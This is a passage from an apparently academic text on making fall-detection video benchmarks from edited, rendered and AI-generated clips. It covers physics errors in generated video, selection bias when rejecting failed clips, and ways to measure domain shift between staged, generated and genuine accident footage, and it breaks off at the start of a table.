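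### Edits that look right and are physically wrong

An edit can look photorealistic and still show something that couldn't happen. Yue and colleagues tested video editors, including recent commercial ones such as Kling 4.0 and Seedance 2.5. They gave each editor 533 tasks in which a change should affect how something else moves, such as removing the float that holds up a toy car. Each task had a correct version for comparison, usually from a physics simulation but filmed in 25 cases.

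Their main score measures how much of the proper change an editor reproduces. For a single quantity, the basic formula is:

score = (edited − original)/(correct − original)

Suppose a ball rolls one metre and hits a box, but would roll three metres without the box. If the editor removes the box and the ball then rolls 1.3 metres, the score is (1.3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.15. The best of the seven editors averaged 0.134, about a seventh of the correct change. A language model judge still rated the videos of all seven above 4 out of 5 for physical plausibility. When it compared the same videos with the correct versions, no editor averaged above 2.20 out of 5 for carrying out the edit.

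The problem is clearest when editors remove an object. In the simulated scenes, six of the seven editors scored at least 0.89 for removing the object, but all six scored close to zero for removing its effect on other objects. The toy car kept floating without its float. In a fall clip, an editor might delete the rug and leave the woman tripping over nothing. Common measures of picture quality don't detect such errors. On three of these measures, the unedited original was closer to the correct video than any editor's output.

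The same weakness can help a robustness benchmark, whose makers usually want the movement to stay the same. Repainting a wall, for example, shouldn't change how anyone falls. Edits that should change the movement, such as adding a wet floor or a sofa where the person lands, are better filmed or simulated. On ten simple cases with rigid objects, VideoPhysEdit, an editor that rebuilds the scene and simulates the physics, scored 0.481, while none of the seven ordinary editors exceeded 0.145.

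Editing methods can get lighting wrong even when nothing needs to move. *BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, 2026) tested object-removal methods on 180 pairs of videos, half filmed from a tripod and half made with a video generator. The methods often erased an object but left its shadow, reflection or footprints. When the object was a light source, the six best methods averaged 3.55 for removing it but only 2.25 for removing its effects. DiffuEraser matched the correct pixels most closely, but three other methods were better at removing such effects. The generated videos may contain physical errors, although people reviewed them.

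Editing daytime footage to look like night can leave the lighting inconsistent. An editor may darken a bedroom but leave a patch of sunlight on the carpet, or darken a street without switching on the headlights. At night, real cameras raise the sensor's sensitivity, which adds noise, and often lengthen the exposure, which blurs a falling person. Many home cameras switch to infrared and record in grey. A darkened clip that is still sharp, noise-free and in colour is therefore easier in some ways than real night footage, and a detector that works on it may still fail in a care home.

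Added rain has similar gaps. An edit may add falling streaks but leave the road dry, the puddles without reflections and people walking at their usual pace. Real weather changes how people behave, as it did when MEVA's actors huddled together in the cold. Keeping behaviour fixed is sensible for testing whether streaks obscure the view, but the score shouldn't be reported as "performance in rain".

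An edit that looks real to people also may not cause the same errors in models as the real condition. The reconstructed animal faces looked right but still lowered accuracy, and a crude grey haze might look fake yet hide exactly what real fog hides. In driving videos, He and colleagues, who made GRAPE-Bench, found that models can rank differently under added bad weather than under real bad weather. Asking viewers whether a clip looks genuine can't detect such a change in ranking.

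Comparing errors clip by clip can show whether an edit is hard for the same reasons as the real condition. Suppose a benchmark's makers film 100 scenes in daylight and again at night, then edit the daylight clips to look like night. A detector gets 70 of the real night clips right and 70 of the edited ones. If the two sets of 30 errors have only nine scenes in common, about what chance would produce, the edit is hard for different reasons from real darkness, even though the scores are equal. Two real takes won't produce identical errors either, so the makers should film the night scenes twice to see how much overlap to expect. If the two real takes share 22 errors, an edited version that shares 20 with either of them is nearly as good as another night of filming.

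## Rendering or generating clips from scratch

Editing requires existing footage of a fall, while a graphics engine or a video generator can produce a fall that never happened. These two tools give the benchmark's makers different kinds of control. In an engine, they can set a lamp's brightness to an exact value, whereas with a generator they describe a dimly lit bedroom in words and then have to watch the clip to check that it shows one.

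### Matched pairs from a graphics engine

A rendered clip needs a scene with furniture, a body, a motion for the body to follow, lamps and a virtual camera. To make a matched pair, the makers render a woman's fall in daylight, change the light and render it again. She trips at the same instant and lands on the same spot in both clips, which no performer can manage. The engine can also save every setting with the clip, so nobody has to estimate the lighting later.

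*BEHAVIOR Vision Suite* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is a toolkit for rendering such clips in simulated homes, offices and shops. Ge and colleagues used it to test models that find and outline objects. For each clip, the software picked a scene, a random camera position and a target object, such as a microwave, then changed one factor smoothly over about 300 frames.

| Factor | Range | Clips | Effect on finding the object |
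|---|---|---|---|
| Moving parts | closed to open | 237 | Worse as doors and drawers opened |
| Lighting | dark to bright | 441 | Better up to medium brightness, then level |
| Visibility | hidden to fully visible | 211 | Much worse when less than half was visible |
| Zoom | close to distant | 215 | Best at moderate zoom |
| Camera pitch | looking up to looking down | 268 | Generally better when looking down |

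They measured how much of an object a cabinet hid by rendering the clip again without the cabinet and comparing the number of the object's pixels that were visible. To do the same, a film crew would have to remove the cabinet and repeat the camera's path exactly. They still didn't isolate visibility completely, because they brought the object into view by moving the camera around it, which slightly changed the viewing angle. They kept this change small by placing the cabinet close to the camera, and randomised the object's starting angle so that the effect would mostly average out.

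Ge and colleagues also took 430 photographs of real objects at five levels of each factor and found similar trends. The zoom photographs covered less than a third of the rendered range because the real lenses couldn't zoom any further.

Some events, such as physically impossible ones, can only be rendered. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice when such events happen. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. When a brick blocks the path, the ball either bounces off, which is possible, or rolls straight through, which isn't. When there is no brick, the ball either rolls straight on, which is possible, or swerves, which isn't. A model can't tell whether the event is possible from the brick or the ball's path alone, so it has to relate the two.

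A fall benchmark could use the same design. Its makers would render a room with and without a loose rug, and for each version they would render one clip in which the woman falls and one in which she walks on. A model that labels a clip as a fall whenever it contains a rug would be right only half the time.

The 1,416 clips in IntPhys 2 come from Unreal Engine, which is mainly used for video games. A spreadsheet lists the factors for each clip, except for 344 clips whose answers Bordes and colleagues keep private. On the main set, people judged 96.4% of the clips correctly. Guessing would give 50%, and the best model in 2025, V-JEPA 2, reached only 57.5%, even though the comparison used each model's best result from several runs. An earlier version of V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys, which has simpler scenes, but 53.8% on IntPhys 2. A high score on one set of rendered scenes may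 therefore be a poor guide to performance on another set from a similar engine.

Engines also record details that people can't reliably judge by watching a video. In *SYNCR*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2026) asked 4,000 questions about sets of two to four clips, such as how many seconds apart two cameras started recording or which object moved fastest. They took the correct answers from the simulators' records. The best model averaged 64.5%, against 89.5% for people, and no model scored above 29.8% on comparing speeds. Similar records for a rendered fall would give the exact frame in which the hip touches the floor.

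### What rendering costs

Rendering takes less time than preparing the tasks and objects. Bordes and colleagues rendered their whole dataset in an hour on several graphics processors, but they had to design the tasks by hand and bought the scenery and objects over about three months. They kept the dataset small because new textures and backgrounds don't create new kinds of test. Ge and colleagues spent a year extending an existing library to 8,841 objects. For more than 2,000 of these, they had to hand-shape the simplified surface that the physics software uses to detect when two things touch.

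A fall benchmark also needs realistic motion. Its makers can record a performer with motion-capture equipment, which brings back the problems of acted falls, or use software that produces movement from a description. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (2026) describes a third way, generating a video and extracting the person's movement from it. This method beat Kimodo, a dedicated motion model, in 58.5% of comparisons on matching the description and in 56.9% on naturalness. The advantage is modest, and the examples include punching and waving, which are easier to judge than a fall.

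Benchmark makers can reuse a motion as often as they like, but the design effect applies to motions as it does to performers. Rendering ten recorded falls in each of 200 rooms produces 2,000 clips that show only ten ways of falling.

Rendered video also looks different from camera footage, and this difference alone can make a model fail, as it did for two of the five that Băltărețu and colleagues tested. Bordes and colleagues tried to compensate by showing people ten ordinary clips first and telling the language models that the video came from a simulator. A conventional fall detector can't be given that information. If it misses most rendered falls in good light, its results in dim light are useless, and the benchmark's makers should leave it out of the comparison.

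Rendering a scene twice doesn't always produce identical clips. Bordes and colleagues rendered five scenes three times each with the same settings, and the clouds differed slightly. People would hardly notice, but such differences could change a model's answer. Makers should hold constant or switch off everything random in the engine, then render some clips twice to check that they match.

### How OmniFall's generated clips were made

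A video generator needs no scenery, objects or recorded motion. Schneider and colleagues used one, Wan 2.2, to make the 12,000 clips in the generated part of OmniFall, with 200 clips for each combination of age group and action. The six age groups run from toddlers to people over 65, and the ten actions include falling, lying on the floor after a fall, lying down on purpose, sitting down and walking. Each clip lasts about five seconds, and the full set lasts 17 hours.

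Schneider and colleagues built every prompt for a fall from one template with 18 blanks. A prompt might describe a short, thin, elderly woman in a cardigan who slips on a wet floor and falls sideways in a care home corridor. It would also give her skin tone and ethnicity, what she was doing beforehand, how she tries to save herself, her facial expression and the position of the camera. They wrote lists of options for the blanks, including 30 causes of a fall, 20 directions and, for each age group, 200 places. They ended each prompt with "Realistic" and "Fully dressed upper body", which they had found improved the results.

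Software filled in the blanks in each prompt with random choices. It used the clip's identifier, such as fall_el_001 for the first fall by an elderly person, to set the starting point for those choices. The same identifier always produces the same prompt, so anyone can check what the makers requested. The same prompt may still produce a different video, because a generator also starts from its own random noise.

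The prompts asked for a stationary camera at eye level, low, high like a security camera or directly overhead. It could film from the front, the back or either side, at a medium or long distance. The prompts also asked for 24, 25 or 30 frames a second, but the finished clips all have 16 because the generator has no way of changing the frame rate.

Wan 2.2 tended to show people smiling as they fell. Schneider and colleagues suspect that this came from training videos with many happy faces, or from tuning towards pleasant results. To counter it, they filled the blank for facial expression from a list of 20 descriptions, such as panicked, but they don't report how often people still smiled. If the smiles had remained only in the falls, a model could have learned to treat them as a sign of falling.

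People then reviewed the clips by hand, removed inappropriate ones and reworded the prompts, repeating this until the whole set was fit to publish. About ten annotators labelled the actions they saw, so a clip that didn't show the requested action could still get a correct label. Annotators found a fall in 2,165 clips, although only 1,200 prompts had asked for one. Many of the extra falls probably came from prompts for a person already on the floor, where the generator added the fall that put them there. In 38% of the clips with a fall, the person is never seen on the floor afterwards, so these clips can't test whether a detector notices someone who stays down.

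The labels for age, build and ethnicity are less certain, because they appear to come from the prompts. If the generator produced a 50-year-old when the prompt specified a 70-year-old, the clip would still be labelled elderly.

### Balanced groups without matched pairs

OmniFall's generated set is balanced, with as many falls requested for elderly people as for young adults. But it contains no matched pairs, because every clip shows a new person in a new place. If a detector misses an elderly woman's fall, there is no clip of a younger woman having the same fall in the same corridor to compare.

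Averages over many clips can replace matched pairs only if everything else is equally mixed in both groups. Comparisons of camera height probably meet this condition, because the software chose the height at random, but comparisons of age don't. Schneider and colleagues gave each age group its own places and clothes, so the elderly people fall in care homes and clinics while the young adults fall in gyms and offices. This makes the clips more believable, but a difference between the age groups could come from the rooms rather than from age.

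Balanced groups also need more clips than matched pairs. If a detector catches about 80% of falls in each of two separate groups of 200 clips, the 95% margin of error on the difference is ±7.8 percentage points. With 200 matched pairs, where the detector's output changes in 10% of the pairs, the margin is about ±4.4 points. Separate groups would need more than 600 clips each to match that precision.

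Benchmark makers can try to get matched pairs of clips by giving a generator images as well as text. In *Prompt-to-Gesture*, Ali, Jirak and colleagues (2026) took the start and end frames from 68 real recordings of people pointing at objects. They prompted Vidu, a video generator, to fill in the movement between the frames with one change at a time, such as a busy background or a faster gesture. This kept the person, the table and the target largely the same.

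The generator didn't keep the movement the same. Average hand speed was 0.33 in the researchers' units with a quiet background. It rose to 0.44 when Ali and colleagues asked for fast motion, but rose further, to 0.47, when they asked for people moving in the background. Perhaps the generator made the whole scene livelier, or perhaps the tracking software picked up the hands of passers-by. In a fall benchmark, a busier room might come with a faster fall, so generated clips need the same check for unwanted changes as edited ones.

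A longer prompt can help keep the rest of a clip the same. To generate a counterpart to an existing clip, *From Priors to Perception* (2026) uses a prompt that specifies the same identities, scale, background and camera behaviour, and rules out new actors and scene cuts. The generator may not follow these instructions, so a rendering engine is the better choice when a benchmark depends on matched pairs. A generator is more useful for showing many different people and rooms.

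### Errors in bodies and physics

Wan 2.2 is no longer among the newest generators, but newer ones still make physical errors. *PVBench* (2026) tested six generators on 600 groups of prompts. Seedance 2.5, the best overall, scored between 80 and 97 on matching the prompt but between 29 and 56 on the physical measures. The two sets of scores measure different things, so the size of the gap means little. For falls, it matters more that the generators did badly on collisions, forces and changes of energy, because a fall involves all three.

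Severely deformed bodies are now fairly rare in generated video. *PhyMotion* (2026) used an AI model to check 3,000 generated videos, and it flagged 2.7% for severe body distortions. At that rate, a set of 12,000 clips would contain about 324. In *HuM-Eval* (2026), which compared eight generators, the largest Wan 2.2 model scored highest for both anatomy (0.783 out of 1) and stable motion (0.891), while some older models scored below 0.30 for motion. Veo 3 drew bodies less well when people touched objects or each other, which could affect clips of falls in which someone grabs a table or a carer.

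Smaller errors of movement are harder to see. *HumanScore* (2026) looks for them in clips from 13 generators by reconstructing the person's skeleton or body surface in three dimensions. It checks for extra limbs, bones that change length, impossible joint angles, body parts that pass through each other, impossible speeds and jerky movement. Five of these six measures use the same formula:

score = 100 × (1 − 0.5 × frequency − 0.3 × severity − 0.2 × persistence)

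Frequency is the share of frames with an error, severity is the average size of the error in those frames, and persistence is the longest unbroken run of errors as a share of the clip. Suppose a knee bends the wrong way in eight consecutive frames of an 80-frame clip, with a severity of 0.5. The score is 100 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.15 − 0.02) = 78. Despite this seemingly tolerable score, the error lasts half a second at 16 frames a second, which could be half the fall.

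One of the tested generators, Seedance 1.0 Pro fast, averaged 97.6 on speed and smoothness but 86.3 on joint angles and colliding body parts. These scores probably overstate how well it would generate falls, because the prompts specified one person in full view in a plain studio with a fixed camera, and the researchers had dropped actions that consistently failed. Reconstruction software also makes mistakes. The makers should test such a measure on real falls before using it to reject clips, since software that assumes smooth movement might treat an abrupt landing as an error.

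### How many attempts a usable set takes

A generator may not produce what the benchmark's makers ask for, so they need to plan to discard some clips. The yield is the share of clips that are usable. If each requested factor appears correctly or not independently of the others, the yield is the product of each factor's probability of appearing correctly.

Suppose a fall benchmark needs clips of an elderly person falling sideways at night, and the generator gets the age, direction and lighting each right 90% of the time. About 73% of the clips would be usable (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729), so 200 good ones would take about 274 attempts on average. With 274 attempts, the makers would fall short about half the time. They would need about 290 to be 95% sure of getting 200 good clips.

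The errors may not be independent, but with three factors this makes a limited difference. The yield is 90% if the same clips fail on all three, and 70% if no clip fails on more than one. Adding factors lowers the yield much more. If the generator had a 90% chance of getting each of the 18 blanks in OmniFall's template right, only about 15% of the clips would match their prompts in every detail. It therefore makes sense to reject a clip only for errors in the correct answer, in the factors that the benchmark will report or in the realism of the fall, and to keep clips with other errors, such as a cardigan of the wrong colour.

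The share of usable clips can fall sharply when the request is unusual. *AnimaSpark* (2026) describes a method for animating 3D objects that gives the generator a picture of an object together with its skeleton. With this input, Seedance 1.0 Pro failed about 60% of the time and Wan 2.2 more than 90%. At those rates, 200 usable clips would take about 500 attempts with Seedance and more than 2,000 with Wan. Training Wan 2.2 further on successful Seedance clips improved its results considerably. A trial of perhaps 50 clips for each condition would reveal such a problem before the benchmark's makers commit to a budget.

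People also have to decide which clips are usable. As with edited clips, separate ratings help. In *PhysicsLENS* (2026), people rate the visible physics and the completion of the task on different scales. For *MotionInsight* (2026), three trained annotators judged each clip and chose from 12 possible causes of failure. Their agreement on the scores was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Recording the cause takes little extra time and shows the makers which part of the prompt to change.

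Specific questions work better than general ones for checking a clip. *PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) had AI models answer 8,920 yes-or-no questions about particular scenes. When a single general question about plausibility replaced these, the models' accuracy fell to chance. Some of that drop comes from the test's design, since half the right answers are yes and half are no, but a general question also gives the people making the clip less to act on. "Does her foot catch on the rug before she falls?" is more useful to them than "Does this look real?" According to *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), AI models can write such questions about as well as people but are worse at answering them, so for now a model can draft the checklist and people should go through it.

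### When the rejected clips are the hard ones

Even careful checking can make a benchmark too easy. Suppose the makers ask a generator for 200 night-time falls, half with the person close to the camera and in full view, and half with the person far away and partly behind furniture. If the generator handles the first kind well but often fails at the second, discarding the failed clips leaves mostly the first kind.

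| Night-time falls | Requested | Usable | Share the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, in full view | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Far away, partly hidden | 100 | 30 | 50% |
| All | 200 | 120 | 80% of the usable clips |

If the usable clips had kept the requested mix, the detector would have caught 70% of the falls. It catches 80% because the generator's weakness left a set in which three-quarters of the clips are easy. If the generator has no such trouble with daylight clips, comparing daylight with dark clips also makes darkness look less harmful than it is.

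The makers should set a quota for each condition, because if they simply continued until they had 200 clips, about 150 would still be easy. Getting 100 clips of each kind would take about 444 attempts rather than 333. If that is too expensive, they can score each kind separately and give both scores equal weight. This brings the figure back to 70%, though the score based on 30 clips will be imprecise.

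Quotas don't remove all the bias. The 30 hard clips that passed review are probably the clearest of their kind, and reviewers may reject a dark clip because they can't see the fall, even though the test was meant to include poor visibility. If an AI checker rejects every clip in which it can't recognise a fall, the benchmark also loses the clips that similar models would fail on. As with edited clips, makers should publish the rejections, here broken down by condition and reason.

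### Events that nobody should film

Generated footage is most valuable for events that would be dangerous or wrong to stage, such as a toddler falling down a flight of stairs or a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) quote a real hospital report of the pill case in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* Their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether AI models that might control robots or smart glasses understand physical danger.

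For the video part, Jindal and colleagues started with injury reports from about 100 American emergency departments and rebalanced them to better represent rare kinds of injury. A language model turned the reports into scenarios and wrote prompts for Veo 3, Google's video generator. Veo 3 then made five- to ten-second clips in which a safe situation becomes unsafe.

Five people watched each clip and judged whether it showed a realistic risk of injury, what kind and how severe. They also marked the last moment a robot could have prevented the injury. Jindal and colleagues kept a clip only if at least 60% of the raters agreed and the times they marked had a standard deviation below one second. They also removed clips that looked unrealistic or broke the laws of physics. Of the 287 clips that remained, 94 show a realistic injury and 193 don't, though some of the 193 could be mistaken for dangerous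 ones. A fall benchmark needs similar near misses, such as someone who stumbles and recovers.

When the scenarios were written out as text, the three leading models of the time identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at recognising risks in video, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% for GPT-5 and a smaller one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last chance to intervene within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average, and within half a second in 56% of the clips.

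Gemini's advantage calls for some caution because Jindal and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to build the benchmark, and how it describes hazards may have shaped the clips. The gap between text and video is also hard to interpret, because a generated clip may show poorly what a written scenario states outright, and the benchmark has no filmed versions for comparison. Requiring the five raters to agree on what they saw gives some protection against unclear clips.

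Requiring people to agree also makes the test easier, because it leaves out clips in which they can't agree when the danger began, and this is often unclear in real accidents. Jindal and colleagues don't say how many clips they rejected or which injuries those clips showed. A count by type of injury would show whether burns, poisonings and falls were equally likely to be kept. By July 2026 Google had added a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with the release of Gemini Robotics 2, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots.

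## Measuring the domain shift between kinds of footage

A benchmark's makers need to know how much staged, found and generated clips of falls differ, and whether the difference affects a fall detector's performance. They can compare the clips' features, train a classifier to predict each clip's source, or train a detector on one source and test it on another. OmniFall suits such comparisons because Schneider and colleagues labelled eight staged datasets, 12,000 generated clips and 818 videos of genuine accidents with the same 16 actions.

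### The distance between two sets of features

A neural network can turn a clip into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content. The Fréchet distance compares two sets of clips by the average and spread of their features:

d² = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the lists of average feature values for the two sets. C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, d² is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature averages 3 in staged clips and 5 in genuine ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, d² is 4 + 1 = 5. Researchers usually report d² and call it the distance.

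The Fréchet video distance normally uses a network that processes several frames together, so it reflects movement as well as appearance. Schneider and colleagues calculated it with two such networks, I3D and VideoMAE, and also with SigLIP2, which processes one frame at a time. With I3D, the distance from the genuine accidents was 61.1 for the generated clips and 103.6 for the nearest staged dataset, CMDFall. The generated clips were also closest to the genuine ones with VideoMAE (2,289) and SigLIP2 (0.40). Each network has its own scale, so distances are comparable only within one network.

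But when Schneider and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, the staged, generated and genuine clips formed largely separate clusters. Both results can be right, because the Fréchet distance compares only averages and covariances. Suppose a feature is −1 in half of the staged clips and 1 in the other half. In the genuine clips, it is 0 in half, −1.41 in a quarter and 1.41 in the remaining quarter. Both sets have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero, yet this feature alone is enough to identify the source of every clip.

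A distance of 61.1 is also small only compared with the other distances. To see what to expect when there is no shift, the makers can split the genuine accidents into two random halves and measure the distance between them. It won't be zero, because estimates from a limited number of clips contain errors. These errors are larger for small datasets, so EDF, a staged dataset with ten videos, may look further from the others than it is.

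### A classifier that names the source

Benchmark makers can measure the shift by training a source classifier on clips labelled as staged, generated or genuine, then testing it on new clips. With two equally common sources, 50% accuracy means the classifier found no difference, and accuracy near 100% means it found a consistent one. The test clips should show new people and rooms, because otherwise the classifier may recognise a laboratory rather than the kind of footage.

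A classifier can easily reach high accuracy at telling datasets apart. *Unbiasing Semantic Segmentation For Robot Perception using Synthetic Data Feature Transfer* (2018) cites earlier work by Torralba and colleagues in which a simple linear classifier could distinguish even carefully built collections of real images.

The classifier may also rely on sharpness and frame rate, which have nothing to do with falls, and could probably do well on those alone. OmniFall's generated clips all run at 16 frames a second with a resolution of 1280 × 720. The genuine videos run at 30 frames a second and vary in resolution, and seven of the eight staged datasets have 480 lines or fewer.

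Software that detects AI-generated video is a kind of source classifier. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, note that these detectors score above 97% on older benchmarks partly because the real and generated videos differ in frame rate and compression. For their own benchmark, they gave real and generated videos the same frame rate, matched their lengths and compressed them as social media platforms do. With each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of the real videos, none of the 18 caught more than 15% of the generated or altered ones.

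They also compressed videos repeatedly to see when WaveRep, one of the strongest detectors, would fail. Within five rounds, its AUC fell from 93% to about 50%, roughly what guessing would give. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random generated video a higher "fake" score than a random real one.

A benchmark's makers can train one classifier to predict each clip's source from the original files, and another after converting every clip to the same resolution, frame rate, length and compression. If accuracy drops from 99% to 60%, the first classifier was mostly detecting the file format. Mild compression is better, because heavy compression can also hide real differences in how people look and move.

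### Whether people can spot generated people

Human viewers can also classify footage by source, but they don't use the same cues as software. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven video generators to make 2,420 counterparts to 271 real clips of people speaking to a camera or an audience. They cut every clip to five seconds, removed the sound and asked student volunteers to label clips as real or fake.

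The volunteers labelled 52.6% of the generated clips and 24.0% of the real clips as fake, an average accuracy of 64.3% over the two kinds. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as barely above chance, which somewhat understates how well the volunteers did. If they had been unable to tell the two kinds apart, they would have flagged 24% of the generated clips too. Their accuracy was still poor, and results varied widely by generator. They caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3 made from a real first frame, hardly more than the share of real clips they flagged.

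LTX 2.3's clips were among the easier ones for software to detect. One detector had an AUC of 83.8% on them, although viewers had almost no success detecting them. As with edited clips, looking real to viewers doesn't show how a model will respond.

Detectors' scores depend heavily on their training data. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on older videos with altered faces, and their AUC on the new clips ranged from 44.0% to 69.7%. Retraining the best one on clips from a single generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, raised its AUC to at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators, none of which had supplied training clips. Its AUC on the fourth, Kling 3.0, stayed at about 70%. Retraining on clips from LTX 2.3 instead made the detector slightly worse on average.

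*SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from training detectors from scratch. Seven of nine reached an AUC of 87% to 99%, even on generators absent from their training data. A low score from an off-the-shelf detector is therefore weak evidence that generated people are indistinguishable from real ones.

Both studies used mostly footage of faces and calm movement. Falls are harder to generate, so generated falls may be easier to tell from real ones. Even if a classifier separates the two perfectly, a fall detector may not rely on the same features, so the makers have to run the detector to find out whether the difference affects it.

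### Training on one source and testing on another

The most direct measure of domain shift is how much a model's performance drops on footage of a different kind from its training footage. Schneider and colleagues trained the same model, VideoMAE, on different parts of OmniFall and tested it on the genuine accidents. The table gives F1 for the fall and for the "fallen" state that follows it.

| Training footage | Fall F1 | Fallen F1 |
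|---|---|---|
| CMDFall, the largest staged dataset | 52.3 | 16.6 |
| All eight staged datasets | 60.5 to 61.2 | 39.4 to 42.6 |
| Generated clips | 64.2 | 42.3 |
| All staged and generated clips | 65.6 | 41.0 |

The second row has ranges because Schneider and colleagues trained two versions, one holding back certain performers for testing and the other certain cameras.

Training on 17 hours of generated clips gave slightly better results than training on up to 61.5 hours of staged falls, which is impressive. The model trained on generated clips detected 72.0% of the genuine falls, compared with 51.1% after training on CMDFall. But it also reported a fall in about 15% of the other segments, and its advantage over the better model trained on staged falls is only three points. The genuine test set has about 570 videos, so the margin of error for the share of falls detected is nearly ±4 points.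 Training on generated clips had no clear advantage in detecting the fallen state, which matters most to someone who can't get up.

Performance can also drop for reasons other than the difference between real and artificial video. The model trained on generated clips had a fall F1 of 64.2 on genuine accidents but only 48.5 on MCFD, a staged dataset with one performer and eight cameras.

None of these models trained on real accidents, so we can't tell whether a score of 64.2 is close to the best achievable on shaky, partly blocked footage or far below it. *Exploring the Impact of Rendering Method and Motion Quality on Model Performance*, by Panev, Kim and colleagues, does compare training on real and rendered video. They filmed 11 everyday activities, such as waving and talking on the phone, in three outdoor places, then rendered the same activities in virtual versions of those places. Models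 trained on the rendered video were 4% to 8% less accurate on real test clips than models trained on real video, even though the main rendered set was about 17 times larger. Rendered people made better training material when they followed recorded body movements than when software estimated their poses from ordinary video, so part of the shift came from the motion rather than the picture.

Artificial footage can also be much worse than this. In an earlier experiment included in Schneider's thesis, models trained on footage from the life-simulation game *The Sims 4* lost accuracy on real recordings of household activities.

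### Whether the distance predicts the loss

If the Fréchet distance predicted how well a training set works, makers could use it to choose footage without training a model first. OmniFall allows a rough check of this. The next table gives each training set's distance from the footage of genuine accidents, and the fall F1 on that footage after training on that set alone. It leaves out MCFD because that set has only one performer and so does not allow a test on new people.

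| Training set | Hours | I3D distance | SigLIP2 distance | Fall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated clips | 16.9 | 61.1 | 0.40 | 64.2 |
| Le2i | 0.8 | 130.0 | 0.65 | 58.8 |
| CMDFall | 7.1 | 103.6 | 0.66 | 52.3 |
| GMDCSA24 | 0.4 | 110.0 | 0.66 | 47.0 |
| EDF | 0.2 | 133.0 | 0.70 | 24.8 |
| UP-Fall | 4.6 | 114.1 | 0.74 | 16.9 |
| OCCU | 0.3 | 164.0 | 0.73 | 14.5 |
| CaucaFall | 0.3 | 134.1 | 0.54 | 13.8 |

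Distance from the genuine accidents correctly predicts how good a model the generated clips produce, but it is unreliable for the rest. CaucaFall is the staged dataset closest to the accidents when measured with SigLIP2, yet it produced the worst model. Le2i produced the best model of the staged datasets, although three of the other six are closer to the accidents when measured with I3D.

A second experiment contradicts the distance more plainly. Schneider and colleagues trained a different model to divide a whole video into labelled stretches, such as walking, falling and lying on the floor. They scored it with F1@50, which counts a predicted stretch as correct only if it has the right label and the time it shares with the true stretch is at least half of the time the two cover together. The model worked from either I3D's or SigLIP2's features, and these are its scores on genuine accidents:

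| Training footage | I3D, which reads motion | SigLIP2, which reads single frames |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | 26.4 | 20.3 |
| Generated | 14.2 | 27.6 |
| Both | 19.5 | 28.6 |

With single frames, training on generated clips again gives better results than training on staged ones. With motion, it scores little more than half as much as staged training, and adding generated clips to the staged ones lowers the score. Yet the same network, I3D, was used to measure distance from the genuine accidents, and by that measure the generated clips were closer (61.1) than the nearest staged dataset (103.6).

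Schneider and colleagues conclude that generated clips supply varied appearances while staged clips are better for learning motion. This fits the physical errors that other researchers have found in generated movement, but a difference in frame rate could also explain it. I3D read 16 consecutive frames at each clip's own frame rate, which covers a full second of a generated clip but only about half a second of a genuine one. The same fall therefore moves almost twice as far between frames in the generated version. SigLIP2 reads single frames and wouldn't be affected. Converting all the clips to one frame rate and repeating the experiment would show whether the generator's movement or the frame rate was responsible.

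The timelines also differ. In CMDFall, every fall ends with the person on the floor and then getting up. Among the genuine accidents with a fall, 55.8% show the person on the floor afterwards and 17.0% show them getting up. For generated clips, the figures are 61.8% and 6.9%. These differences may hurt a model that learns what usually follows a fall, but they can't explain why the two kinds of features gave opposite results, because the timelines were the same for both.

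### Whether variety explains the gain

Schneider and colleagues suggest that the generated and genuine clips are similar because both include many outdoor scenes, which none of the staged datasets has. They think this partly explains why training on generated clips led to better fall detection. Results from the individual staged datasets give this view some support. Le2i, with less than an hour of video and nine performers but four settings, did better than CMDFall, which has seven hours and 50 performers. GMDCSA24, with only four people in three homes, did far better than UP-Fall, which has 17 people in one laboratory. Variety of places seems to matter more than hours of footage, but seven datasets that differ in many other ways aren't enough to be sure.

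If the whole gain comes from outdoor scenes, it is of little use to a care home. The makers could check this by scoring indoor and outdoor accidents separately. They could also train a model on only the indoor generated clips, which should be about half of the set, since the prompts drew on 100 indoor and 100 outdoor places for each age group. If that model still does better on indoor accidents than the model trained on staged clips, outdoor scenes don't explain the whole gain.

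Shifts within the generated footage raise the same question. A model that Schneider and colleagues trained on generated young and middle-aged adults missed noticeably more falls by generated toddlers, children and elderly people. But the age groups also appear in different places, so the model may have had trouble with the care homes and playgrounds rather than with the people's bodies.

### When the scenery gives away the action

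An older experiment, SynAPT, shows how scenery can decide whether artificial footage seems good enough. Kim and colleagues first trained models on 150,000 rendered clips or on an equally large set of real YouTube clips, then trained them further on six real datasets. To measure how far objects and scenery give away the action in each dataset, they used a network that had learned only from photographs. They kept it unchanged, trained a simple classifier on its features, and calculated:

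bias = log₂(accuracy of the classifier/accuracy of guessing)

On UCF101, a set of YouTube clips with 101 actions, the classifier was right 65.3% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. That is roughly 66 times as often, which gives a bias of 6.04. A score of 0 would mean that objects and scenery don't help identify the action. The last two columns show one network's final accuracy in percent.

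| Dataset | Bias | Real clips first | Rendered clips first |
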